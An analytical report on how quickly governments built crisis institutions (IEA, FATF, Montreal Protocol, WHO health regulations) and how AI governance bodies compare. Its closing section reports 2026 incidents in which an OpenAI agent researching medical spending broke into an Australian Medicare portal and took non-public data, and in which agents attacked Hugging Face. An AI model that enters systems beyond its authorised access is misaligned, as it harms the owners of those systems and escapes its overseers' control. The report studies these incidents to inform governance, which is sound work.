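Arab oil producers cut their output in October 1973 and stopped selling to the United States and some other countries that supported Israel. Prices roughly quadrupled. Importing countries initially competed for the remaining oil, but in February 1974 the United States invited the main importers to a conference in Washington. Sixteen of them signed an agreement creating the International Energy Agency (IEA) that November, 13 months after the embargo began. They applied it provisionally at once, although it did not formally enter into force until January 1976.

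Members had to hold emergency stocks, initially equal to 60 days of imports and later 90, and to share oil in a severe shortage. To prevent a lack of consensus from blocking action, the founders agreed that emergency measures would go ahead if the agency's staff found that supplies had fallen by 7%, unless a large majority of members voted to stop them. The founders also proceeded without France, which distrusted American leadership of the project and joined only in 1992.

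The sharing scheme proved less useful than the stocks. When the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies in 1979, panic buying drove up prices, but the overall shortfall was too small to trigger sharing. Members later made more flexible arrangements to release stocks together. They agreed to do so four days after Hurricane Katrina reached the American coast in 2005, and five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Setting up the agency had taken more than a year, but the speed of these later decisions matters more for emergencies. Members could act that quickly only because they had already built up the stocks and agreed on who could call for a release.

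Leaders of the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, in Paris in July 1989. They did so because governments were worried about the profits of the drug trade, not in response to any single disaster. States had already agreed in a UN treaty of December 1988 to make laundering those profits a crime. The task force had 16 members at first, and by April 1990 it had produced 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks should identify their customers. It added rules on the financing of terrorism seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

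None of this needed ratification, because the recommendations are not legally binding. Instead, the FATF relies on inspections by other members and, since 2000, public lists of places that fall short. Banks treat business with a listed country as riskier, so a listing can be costly even for a government that never agreed to the rules. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to the standards. Many have passed the required laws but prosecuted few launderers, and nobody knows how much laundering the system prevents.

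### Tightening the ozone rules

Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on a framework convention in March 1985, but it set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British researchers published evidence of a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs. It entered into force in January 1989.

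The Montreal Protocol's initial cut of half soon proved too small, but its adjustment rule let members go further. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers if two-thirds vote in favor, including most of the richer members present and most of the developing ones. The change binds every member, even those that voted against it, about six months after the UN circulates it, and no parliament has to ratify it again. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

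At their June 1990 meeting in London, members used both procedures. They adjusted the limits on the original CFCs from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and this took effect eight months later, in March 1991. They also passed an amendment that covered more chemicals and set up a fund to help developing countries. It took effect after 25 months, in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it. In 1992 members adjusted the limits again and brought the end of CFC production in rich countries forward to 1996.

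This comparison is unusually close because the same governments met in the same week with the same scientific evidence, although the amendment's content was harder. But most of the 17-month difference comes from the wait for ratifications, which the adjustment rule removes. Members have normally made adjustments by consensus, so the right to vote may have worked mainly by discouraging lone objectors.

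The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls the Montreal Protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history and cites it as an example of swift action. It seems swift when measured from the Antarctic evidence, since governments reached agreement 28 months later, but that was more than 13 years after the first warning in 1974.

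### Health emergencies

The International Health Regulations require states to report outbreaks that could spread. Until 2005 this duty covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had been discussing a revision since 1995 and still had not finished it in 2003, when SARS, a lung disease the old rules did not cover, spread to more than two dozen countries. The WHO issued global alerts and travel advice before its members had given it clear authority to do so. Olsson and Verbeek (2016), in *International organisations and crisis management*, use the WHO's handling of SARS to study how time pressure and existing legal powers affect who makes decisions in a crisis.

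Members adopted the revised regulations in May 2005, and these entered into force in June 2007. They apply automatically to every member that does not reject them in time. A state has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and another 24 hours to notify the WHO if the event meets the criteria. It must report an event that meets at least two of four criteria: the event has a serious effect on public health, is unusual, might spread abroad, or might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. These criteria replace the list of diseases, so the rules can cover a disease that nobody has seen before.

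The WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts. This doesn't require a vote of member states, but the recommendations that come with the declaration aren't binding. The time from warning to declaration has varied a lot. *Ebola* (Busby, Grépin and Youde, 2016) reports that the WHO received official notice of Ebola in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until early August. For COVID-19, the declaration came 30 days after the first reports from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and a week after the experts first met and failed to agree.

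The COVID-19 declaration was quick by the standards of diplomacy, but many governments did little about it for weeks. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how countries then responded differently, with Sweden relying largely on voluntary measures and China imposing strict controls. They cite estimates of 19 million to 36 million excess deaths worldwide. Eijking (2026), in *Time frames*, worries that rapid-response mechanisms may weaken the usual checks on overconfident experts, and argues that knowledge produced to meet an urgent deadline differs from other expertise.

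Governments negotiated two sets of new rules after COVID-19. In June 2024 they amended the health regulations, adding a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency. The changes took effect for most members in September 2025, but the United States rejected them. The separate Pandemic Agreement, which covers wider questions such as access to vaccines, took until May 2025. Even then, members postponed one of the hardest parts, an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they receive in return, which they aimed to settle by May 2026. States cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

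### How the cases compare

The table shows the number of months between each agreement and the event that most directly prompted it. Choosing that event takes some judgement, especially for the FATF, where the starting point is the UN drug treaty.

| Agreement | Starting event | Months to agreement | Months to binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 | 6 |
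| Nuclear assistance | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 | 10 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 98 | 126 |
| International Energy Agency | Oil embargo, October 1973 | 13 | 27 (applied provisionally from 13) |
| Financial Action Task Force | UN drug treaty, December 1988 | 7 | Never binding |
| Montreal Protocol | Antarctic ozone evidence, May 1985 | 28 | 44 |
| Revised health regulations | SARS alert, March 2003 | 26 | 51 |
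| Amended health regulations | COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | 52 | 68 |
| Pandemic Agreement | COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | 64 | More than 75 |

The quickest agreement in the table took five months. At the recent pace of improvement, the length of tasks AI models can handle would more than double in that time. A new treaty would therefore come too late for the incident that prompted it and would at best be ready for the next one.

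### Do governments move quickly when they want to?

Gabriela Ramos believes governments can act together quickly in a crisis. She was chief of staff at the OECD and prepared its leader's part in G20 summits. Writing in IPS Journal after the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, she recalled that governments in past crises worked out what a new body had to do and then set it up, without spending years negotiating long texts or waiting for an ideal institution. Her examples include the International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force, and she wants governments to create an international AI body in the same way.

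The IEA and the 1986 conventions support her. In both cases, governments showed willingness well before the result, for example by holding the Washington conference and by deciding early to start drafting. The Soviet Union also sent experts to the drafting talks and, in late August, gave foreign specialists a great deal of information about the accident.

Her other example, the OECD's work on tax avoidance by large companies, is less helpful. Governments took about eight years, from 2013 to 2021, to agree on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, and by her own account the deal unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States.

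General willingness alone also does not easily explain the pairs in the table. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents, but they took eight years to agree on reactor safety. In London, they could tighten an existing limit much sooner than they could bring an amendment into force. Ramos could reply that governments wanted the warnings more than they wanted outside rules for their reactors, and that is probably true. But then "when they want to" has to mean that they want a particular duty, given the burdens it brings, and not merely that they want to deal with the danger. A government may sincerely want to prevent an AI disaster and still refuse to let foreigners examine its companies' models.

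### Does fast action need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues expect that rapid progress on governing AI may become possible only after a crisis, but they don't think a crisis is enough. In their account, governments and the public must also see the event as a shared danger, someone must have accepted authority to act, institutions must be able to turn decisions into action, and the main powers' interests must be close enough for reforms to last. The financial crisis of 2008 met these conditions fairly well. All the major economies suffered at once, officials broadly understood how the panic spread, and central banks already had emergency powers. Governments set up the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, in April 2009, seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules they had to live with.

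The paper's second case is WannaCry, a computer attack in May 2017 that locked victims' files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name. Britain later reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies, but the attack led to very little new international governance. The paper attributes this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. WannaCry may be a closer parallel to an AI incident than Chernobyl, since the harm travelled through networks and a private individual stopped it before governments could coordinate.

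Chesterman goes further and thinks major change in global institutions requires a crisis. He notes that the League of Nations and the UN each followed a world war, and that the IAEA followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the IAEA began work only in 1957, 12 years after the bombings, so governments can take years to set up an institution even when a crisis has prompted it.

All these lists consist mainly of institutions that exist, which makes crises look more effective at prompting governments to act than they are. Suppose 20 disasters occur and two each lead to a quick treaty. Anyone who studies the two treaties will find a disaster behind both, even though only one disaster in ten produced a treaty. To correct for this, we also have to look at disasters after which governments did little.

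In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal killed thousands of people. An international labour convention on major industrial accidents followed only in 1993, and few states have ratified it. The harm at Bhopal stayed largely within one country, while fallout from Chernobyl reached many countries whose governments had no control over the plant. COVID-19 killed far more people than any other event in the table, but it led to the slowest results apart from the reactor convention. It affected every country, but it also divided rich and poor governments over vaccines and pathogen samples. As in the delay model, a crisis makes waiting more harmful but can also make the terms more valuable.

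The FATF shows that governments can sometimes act fairly fast without a catastrophe. The ozone case is less clear evidence of this because, although the loss of ozone over Antarctica had caused no visible deaths, its discovery was alarming and easy to picture. A visible shock therefore seems helpful but neither necessary nor sufficient, and its severity is a poor guide to how quickly governments will agree.

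The fast cases were more alike in what they required of governments than in how many governments took part. The notification convention required warnings, the IEA asked members to stockpile and share oil, and the FATF asked for rules that many finance ministries already wanted. Experts had also done much of the work beforehand. A small membership was less important. The IEA and the FATF each began with 16 members, but 62 states helped draft the nuclear conventions and finished in less than four weeks. Low thresholds for entry into force helped there, as did leaving out nuclear weapons, the most contentious subject.

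These patterns come from a handful of cases, and governments may also choose narrow duties when they don't intend to do much. A quick agreement to send warnings would be useful for AI, but it would not slow a race between companies or make their models safer. The eight years governments took to agree on reactor safety are probably a better guide to how long an agreement on those problems would take.

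### Where the analogies fail for AI

Chesterman quotes the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who criticizes governance "grounded in shallow analogies to past technologies or legacy institutions". The same criticism could apply to the cases above, because several of them depended on facts about the technology that do not hold for AI.

Other countries could detect the fallout from Chernobyl, so the Soviet Union was unlikely to be able to hide the accident for long. Workers at a Swedish power station set off radiation alarms on 28 April, before Moscow had announced anything, and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union. An attack by an AI agent may be harder to detect and trace, because it may look like ordinary hacking and could pass through rented computers in several countries. The ruthenium case shows that a source can remain unknown even when the evidence is physical and governments share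 their measurements.

AI also differs from nuclear power in who has the information. The nuclear convention covers private operators as well as state ones, but it relies on each government to know what is happening at its power stations. Governments can find out because reactors need licences, stay in one place and can be inspected. For AI, the developer may be the only party that knows what a model did. Chesterman notes that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Governments still have power over these companies, but a notification treaty would first need domestic laws that make them disclose the facts. Companies in other fields have sometimes acted before governments, as tanker owners did on compensation for oil spills, though that depended on the owners' interests.

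The ozone rules had an economic advantage that AI limits would lack. A few firms made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest producers came to see that they could sell substitutes. CFCs were useful, but no government expected them to decide the balance of power. The United States and China see frontier AI as a source of economic and military advantage. Companies have no safer substitute to sell for the same purposes, so the two countries would give up much more by limiting AI than they did by limiting CFCs.

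The IEA's founders had similar interests because they all imported oil and feared the same shortage, whereas the states that matter most for frontier AI are rivals. Rivals can still agree, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1986 on exchanging warnings of nuclear accidents. Each wanted to know about the other's accidents, and reporting its own did little harm once neighbours could detect them. Warnings about escaped AI agents could do Washington and Beijing more harm if they revealed how the agents worked.

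Defining what states should report is also harder for AI. The nuclear convention lists kinds of facility that have changed little in 40 years, but a list of dangerous AI models could be out of date within months. The health regulations offer a better pattern, because their four questions concern an event's effects rather than the particular disease. But questions about effects, like most existing laws on reporting AI incidents, could miss a dangerous capability until someone used it.

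## The record of AI agreements and intergovernmental bodies since 2019

Governments have been making agreements about AI since 2019, so we have direct evidence as well as comparisons with reactors and oil. The table covers planned diplomacy, where officials worked to a timetable with no emergency under way. We count the time taken for the summits and the Evian meeting from the previous meeting in the series, except for Bletchley, which we count from Britain's announcement of the summit. We count the rest from when officials or experts began work.

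| Instrument | Start | Adoption (months taken) | Entry into force | Members | Duties | Means of acting in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | September 2018 | May 2019 (8) | Never binding | 42 states at first | Follow broad principles for trustworthy AI | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation | November 2019 | November 2021 (24) | Never binding | 193 states | Follow ethical principles and report on progress every few years | None |
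| G7 Hiroshima Process | May 2023 | October 2023 (5) | Never binding | G7 and EU, later a wider Friends Group | Encourage developers to follow a code of conduct | None |
| Council of Europe convention | April 2022 | May 2024 (25) | Not in force in October 2026 | 21 signatories, one ratification | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | None |
| Bletchley summit | June 2023 | November 2023 (5) | Never binding | 28 states and the EU | Identify shared risks and cooperate on research | None |
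| Seoul summit | November 2023 | May 2024 (6) | Never binding | 27 states and the EU, at ministerial level | Work towards common thresholds for severe risks | None |
| International Network | May 2024 | November 2024 (6) | No treaty | 10 founding members | Test models and do research together | Can share findings but cannot give orders |
| Paris summit | May 2024 | February 2025 (9) | Never binding | About 60 signatories | Support inclusive and sustainable AI | None |
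| New Delhi summit | February 2025 | February 2026 (12) | Never binding | About 90 signatories | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and safety | None |
| G7 meeting in Evian | June 2025 | June 2026 (12) | Never binding | G7 | Political statements only | Leaders can confer at short notice but have no permanent staff |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | October 2023 | August 2025 (22) | No treaty | All UN members | Publish a yearly scientific report and meet once a year | Panel can publish extra briefs |

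None of these agreements gives anyone authority to act in an emergency. The two quickest were soft law and took five months each, the same as the nuclear conventions after Chernobyl. The slowest took about two years. UNESCO and the UN had to satisfy more than 190 states, while the Council of Europe had fewer than 60 negotiating parties but was writing binding law. This is what the bargaining theories predict, though eleven cases are too few to separate the effect of the number of parties from the effect of binding duties.

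A timeline can show that a text came too late for a particular model and which stage took longest, but not whether the text changed anyone's behaviour. The OECD's principles have no legal force, but some of their influence came through a later law, the EU's AI Act, which defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD does. The table also leaves out texts that governments abandoned, which makes AI diplomacy look more productive than it was.

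Governments have also missed a deadline they set themselves, which is better evidence. In Seoul, ministers said they would develop proposals for thresholds at which a model's abilities pose a severe risk, for discussion before the Paris summit. The summit took place nine months later and ended without agreed thresholds.

### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty in the table took two years to write. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU and 11 non-member states joined the Council's members in the talks. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed one, which the EU had deposited on 15 May. The treaty still needed four more,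 and because the EU is not a Council member, at least three of those had to come from members.

A three-month wait follows the fifth ratification. If the four missing ratifications had all arrived on 4 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, nearly three years after its adoption and 31 months after it opened for signature. Such a delay is normal for the Council of Europe. Its Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, took effect 31 months after opening for signature, and its 1981 data-protection convention took 56 months.

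Signatures came more easily. Ten signatories, including the United States, Britain and the EU, signed on the first day in September 2024, and Albania became the 21st in June 2026. A Council of Europe (2026) leaflet includes all G7 members among the signatories. France, Germany and Italy have not signed individually, so they must be included through the EU's signature.

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). It has the form of a treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. A government gets credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty as soon as it signs, whereas ratifying may require a parliamentary vote, a legal review and new domestic rules. Ratifications would also create a conference of the parties to interpret the convention and monitor how members apply it, which some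 governments may prefer to avoid. Signing still has some legal effect, since general treaty law bars a signatory from defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

Jimoh's explanation is plausible, but we can't easily distinguish a government that is avoiding scrutiny from one with a full parliamentary calendar. The Budapest comparison suggests that ordinary procedure could account for all of the delay so far.

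The delay probably matters little for AI emergencies, because the convention has no procedure for warning other governments about an incident. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. Members can choose how to deal with private companies. Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures", while the EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to companies directly. The EU will do so through its AI Act, which it passed before signing the convention.

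### How the summits changed their subject

Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023, where participants mainly discussed the most serious dangers of frontier models. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France then held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

The summit hosts had different interests. President Macron wanted investment in European AI and announced €109 billion of it around the Paris meeting. India wanted AI to be affordable and useful in poorer countries. The summits also attracted more governments, most of which have no frontier developer to regulate. These newcomers gain more from discussing access to computing power than from discussing how to test models they don't build. So as the series became more representative, safety became one topic among several.

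American policy changed too. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, where his vice-president, JD Vance, said that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The United States refused to sign the final statement, which had about 60 signatories, including China. Britain also refused, but it objected that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

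The Paris statement imposed no binding duties, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers, did not sign it. Neither did the United Kingdom, which founded the summit series and found the text too vague. By Underdal's law of the least ambitious program, a weak enough text should have satisfied everyone. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, which emphasised voluntary cooperation. Since they wanted different things from an AI agreement, a text that both could sign was unlikely to require much of either.

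The gaps between summits have also grown, from six months to nine and then twelve. Governments can arrange extra meetings, so the gaps don't limit how fast they could respond. But officials who meet once a year have fewer chances to build the personal ties that Hardt found so useful in peace operations.

### The network of testing institutes

The International Network, which links national AI security institutes and similar bodies, may be the summits' most practical product for an emergency. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. In Seoul, ten states and the EU declared that they intended to connect such bodies, and the network first met in San Francisco six months later. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

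The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025, after Britain had replaced the word with "security" in its own institute's name and the United States had replaced it with "standards and innovation". The work stayed much the same. Members compare methods for testing models, run joint tests and share research. Several have tested AI agents together and found, among other things, how much results can depend on how testers set up a task.

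The network has no legal power over companies, so it can't demand a model, set a binding standard or order a shutdown. Its founding mission doesn't oblige members to warn one another about incidents. Access to unreleased models depends on what each national institute can arrange, and an institute may have promised a company not to share its findings.

Even so, these people are best equipped for the third step of a response, assessing how serious a problem is. They know each other and have worked on the same tests. If an agent escaped in one member country, that country's institute could phone the others within minutes, provided the company had told it and its government allowed the call. No comparable group includes both American and Chinese testers.

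### The UN Panel and Dialogue

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in October 2023. In September 2024, its final report recommended an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. All 193 member states accepted both recommendations that month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, but left the details for later.

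| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres convenes the advisory body | October 2023 | – |
| States adopt the Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | 11 |
| General Assembly sets the terms of the Panel and Dialogue | August 2025 | 11 |
| General Assembly appoints the Panel | February 2026 | 5½ |
| Panel publishes its preliminary report | July 2026 | 4½ |
| First Dialogue meets in Geneva | July 2026 | Less than 1 |
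| Second Dialogue due in New York | May 2027 | 10 |

The Panel's first report came 32 months after the advisory body and nearly five years after Guterres first called for stronger governance of new technologies in 2021.

Governments took far longer to agree on the Panel than the Panel took to write its report. Diplomats began negotiating its terms in January 2025, and Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes a third draft from late June that expressly limited the resolution to non-military AI. The General Assembly adopted the final version without a vote on 26 August, according to the UN's record of the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). By then, 22 of the 32 months leading up to the report had passed. Choosing 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates took most of the next six months,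 and the members then produced a 59-page report in less than five.

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley, a week after Guterres convened his advisory body. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, after six and a half months, about a fifth of the time the UN needed for its own scientific report. The Bletchley report was narrower, covering the safety of general-purpose AI, and governments did not have to negotiate the creation of a permanent body first.

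The UN's advisory body published an interim report within two months, so the UN's size can't be the whole explanation for the delay. Guterres had picked that body's members himself, and the UN slowed down when the task passed to the Panel, whose terms every state had to accept. In return, the Panel has a mandate from the whole Assembly and a fixed term until February 2029, so it doesn't depend on the next summit host's goodwill.

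The Panel's mandate is narrow because it assesses the science of AI and does not prescribe policy, as CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, explains. Its preliminary report found that AI could greatly advance health care, education and productivity, but that countries would share the benefits unequally unless governments invested in infrastructure and skills (Media Rights Agenda, *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, 2026).

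The Panel can also publish shorter briefs between its annual reports. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions one on AI agents, published as the General Assembly opened in September, among that week's developments. The brief described the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in mid-July, so the Panel took about two months to publish an account available to every government. That was too late to help stop the agents, but in time to inform September's debates.

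*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 people took part in the first Dialogue. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, not negotiation. The Assembly also gave it no new money from the regular budget, so it relies on donations and existing staff (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Camelli and de Mooij wanted governments to use the first two Dialogues to prepare a "roadmap" with annexes on matters such as testing frontier models. Because states cannot negotiate at the Dialogue, they would have to bargain over the roadmap elsewhere.

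They may not get an early chance to strengthen the format. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the only planned review of them is in 2027 or 2028. He expected the recent alarm about AI to change little at the UN in the short run. But states can propose a new resolution at any time, as the United States and China both did in 2024.

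### From consensus to contested votes

Agreement on AI at the UN has weakened as the institutions have taken shape. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, which 140 countries backed, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The resolution on the Panel and Dialogue also passed without a vote. But when the Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and argued that the Panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, as Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* (2026) reports. Under a strict consensus rule, the US objection would have stopped the appointments, but because the Assembly could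 vote, it went ahead without American support.

In a much closer vote in November, the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian resolution by 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution, co-authored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, called for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposed a monopoly by a few companies and states. Russia's deputy UN envoy accused Western governments of trying to postpone important decisions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). His account is one-sided, and many of the 57 may have been voting against Russia as much as against the text. Even so, fewer than half of the UN's members supported the resolution, so it can hardly form the basis for common action.

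Governments are paying attention to AI. In September, 128 of 194 delegations raised it in the UN General Assembly's general debate, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). But at a Security Council meeting that same month, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Counting speeches measures interest in AI, which governments with opposite aims can share.

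### Rival groupings

The United States and China have each promoted their own group. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries. That December, the United States launched Pax Silica with allies including Japan and South Korea to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs and to make members less dependent on rivals for them.

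Neither group set out to handle AI incidents. Pax Silica might reach decisions quickly because its members share an interest in supply chains, as the International Energy Agency's founders did in oil. But its membership limits what it could do in an AI emergency involving both the United States and China. The Chinese plan would face the same limit as long as the United States does not take part.

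The groups also affect talks elsewhere. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that opposing global rules would help some major powers preserve their technological lead through monopoly, and Trump told the Assembly that the United States was far ahead and meant to stay there. Governments that see a proposed safety rule as a way for a rival to gain an advantage will take longer to accept it, whatever it contains. But other states don't always have to choose a side. India joined Pax Silica in the same week of February 2026 that it hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration China also endorsed.

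### The case for slow and inclusive bodies

Defenders of these institutions reply that critics are judging them by a task they were never given, since the Panel's job is to provide common evidence and the Dialogue's is to let every state discuss it. Camelli and de Mooij accept that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards, but they think the UN has the advantage of legitimacy because it alone can bring all governments together with the companies and the people AI affects. They note that 118 countries had no part in existing international AI initiatives, and that more than 150 have no large computing hubs for AI.

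By this standard the first Dialogue did well. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a debate on AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. He presumably meant debates in forums devoted to AI, such as the summits, since every UNESCO member had already adopted the recommendation on AI ethics. That would still make about two-thirds of the delegations newcomers to such forums.

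Including more governments in AI discussions may also help in an emergency. At November's AI safety summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed an off switch. She wants the right to switch a system off to be a condition of buying it. This wouldn't stop an agent that attacked from abroad, but a small state could write the condition into its own contracts without waiting for a treaty. Governments that have never discussed AI are less likely to think of adding one.

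The defence is correct about these bodies' mandates and much of their value. The original criticism still stands, because governments haven't given the emergency task to any other international body either. The defence also doesn't justify all of the delay, since the purpose was to share evidence and most of the 32 months went on deciding who would share it and on what terms. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who supports a UN role, suggests that the UN should concentrate on problems no country can solve alone, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This would bring the Panel and Dialogue closer to an emergency role without giving the UN power over companies.

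### The calendar ahead

The United States, which opposes new oversight bodies, hosts the G20 leaders' meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The General Assembly is due to hold a plenary on the 15th. The Russian resolution, which would not be binding if adopted, also comes before the full Assembly this month.

Britain, which started the AI safety summits, takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and may well give AI risks more prominence there. The G20 is a useful forum because both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus, so the United States could block any proposal Britain puts on the agenda. Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva, also in 2027.

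In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres proposed a one-year deadline for a framework on AI risks, the most ambitious of the upcoming deadlines (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He wants independent tests of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. The hosts' closing text is a political appeal without firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to lead the effort.

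States would have until November 2027, with the Dialogue in May falling about halfway through. The last time the UN attempted something similar, members took 11 months to agree on the terms of a panel that could only write reports, even though they had already accepted the idea in principle. A framework with independent oversight would be a much larger commitment, and the United States is further from agreement now than it was then. The UN talks on autonomous weapons are an even less encouraging precedent, because shortly before the Barbados summit, governments extended them until 2028.

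## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Governments choose the dates of their summits and declarations, but in the summer of 2026 they had to respond to two unscheduled events, when OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and then into Hugging Face. Both were AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits in a way that could cause serious harm. Neither is known to have done lasting damage, so they can't show how governments would cope with a catastrophe. But unusually full public accounts of who knew what and when let us see how long each stage of the response took.

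### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and kept a public portal of health spending statistics. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the portal and retrieved non-public data as well as the public figures. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that, as far as the government could tell at the time, the agent did not reach any personal information.

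Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The date of the technical briefing comes from National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. All dates are Australian.

| Event | Date | Days since the break-in |
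|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 92 |
| OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 22 September | 95 |
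| Prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th in the United States when it happened. Counting from 18 June to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days, but the gap was 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone. National Herald dates the break-in to 18 July, which the tabled papers contradict.

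OpenAI told the agency nothing for the first 83 of the 88 days before the portal went offline. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI seems not to have known about the incident either, since it found it only later, in a review of billions of agent runs. It then took at least 29 more days to email the agency, which is harder to explain because the company had already recorded the incident. Australian agencies could in principle have noticed the break-in themselves, and an inquiry will examine why they didn't.

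The government's own delays were shorter. OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and a weekend passed before staff began checking whether the flaw was real. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that assistant minister Andrew Charlton said incident reports must be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and complained that OpenAI's had failed on all three counts. But companies can only use the right address if governments tell them what it is. The nuclear notification convention solved this problem 40 years ago by making each state name a contact point.

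Services Australia rated the incident as low impact. That was reasonable for a data breach that seemed to involve no personal records, but the rating did not take into account that an AI agent had caused it. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later called it the first known case of an AI agent getting into Australian government systems without permission. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on the ninth day after the email, when a minister's adviser asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute. Until then, the institute had nothing to pass on to its counterparts in the International Network.

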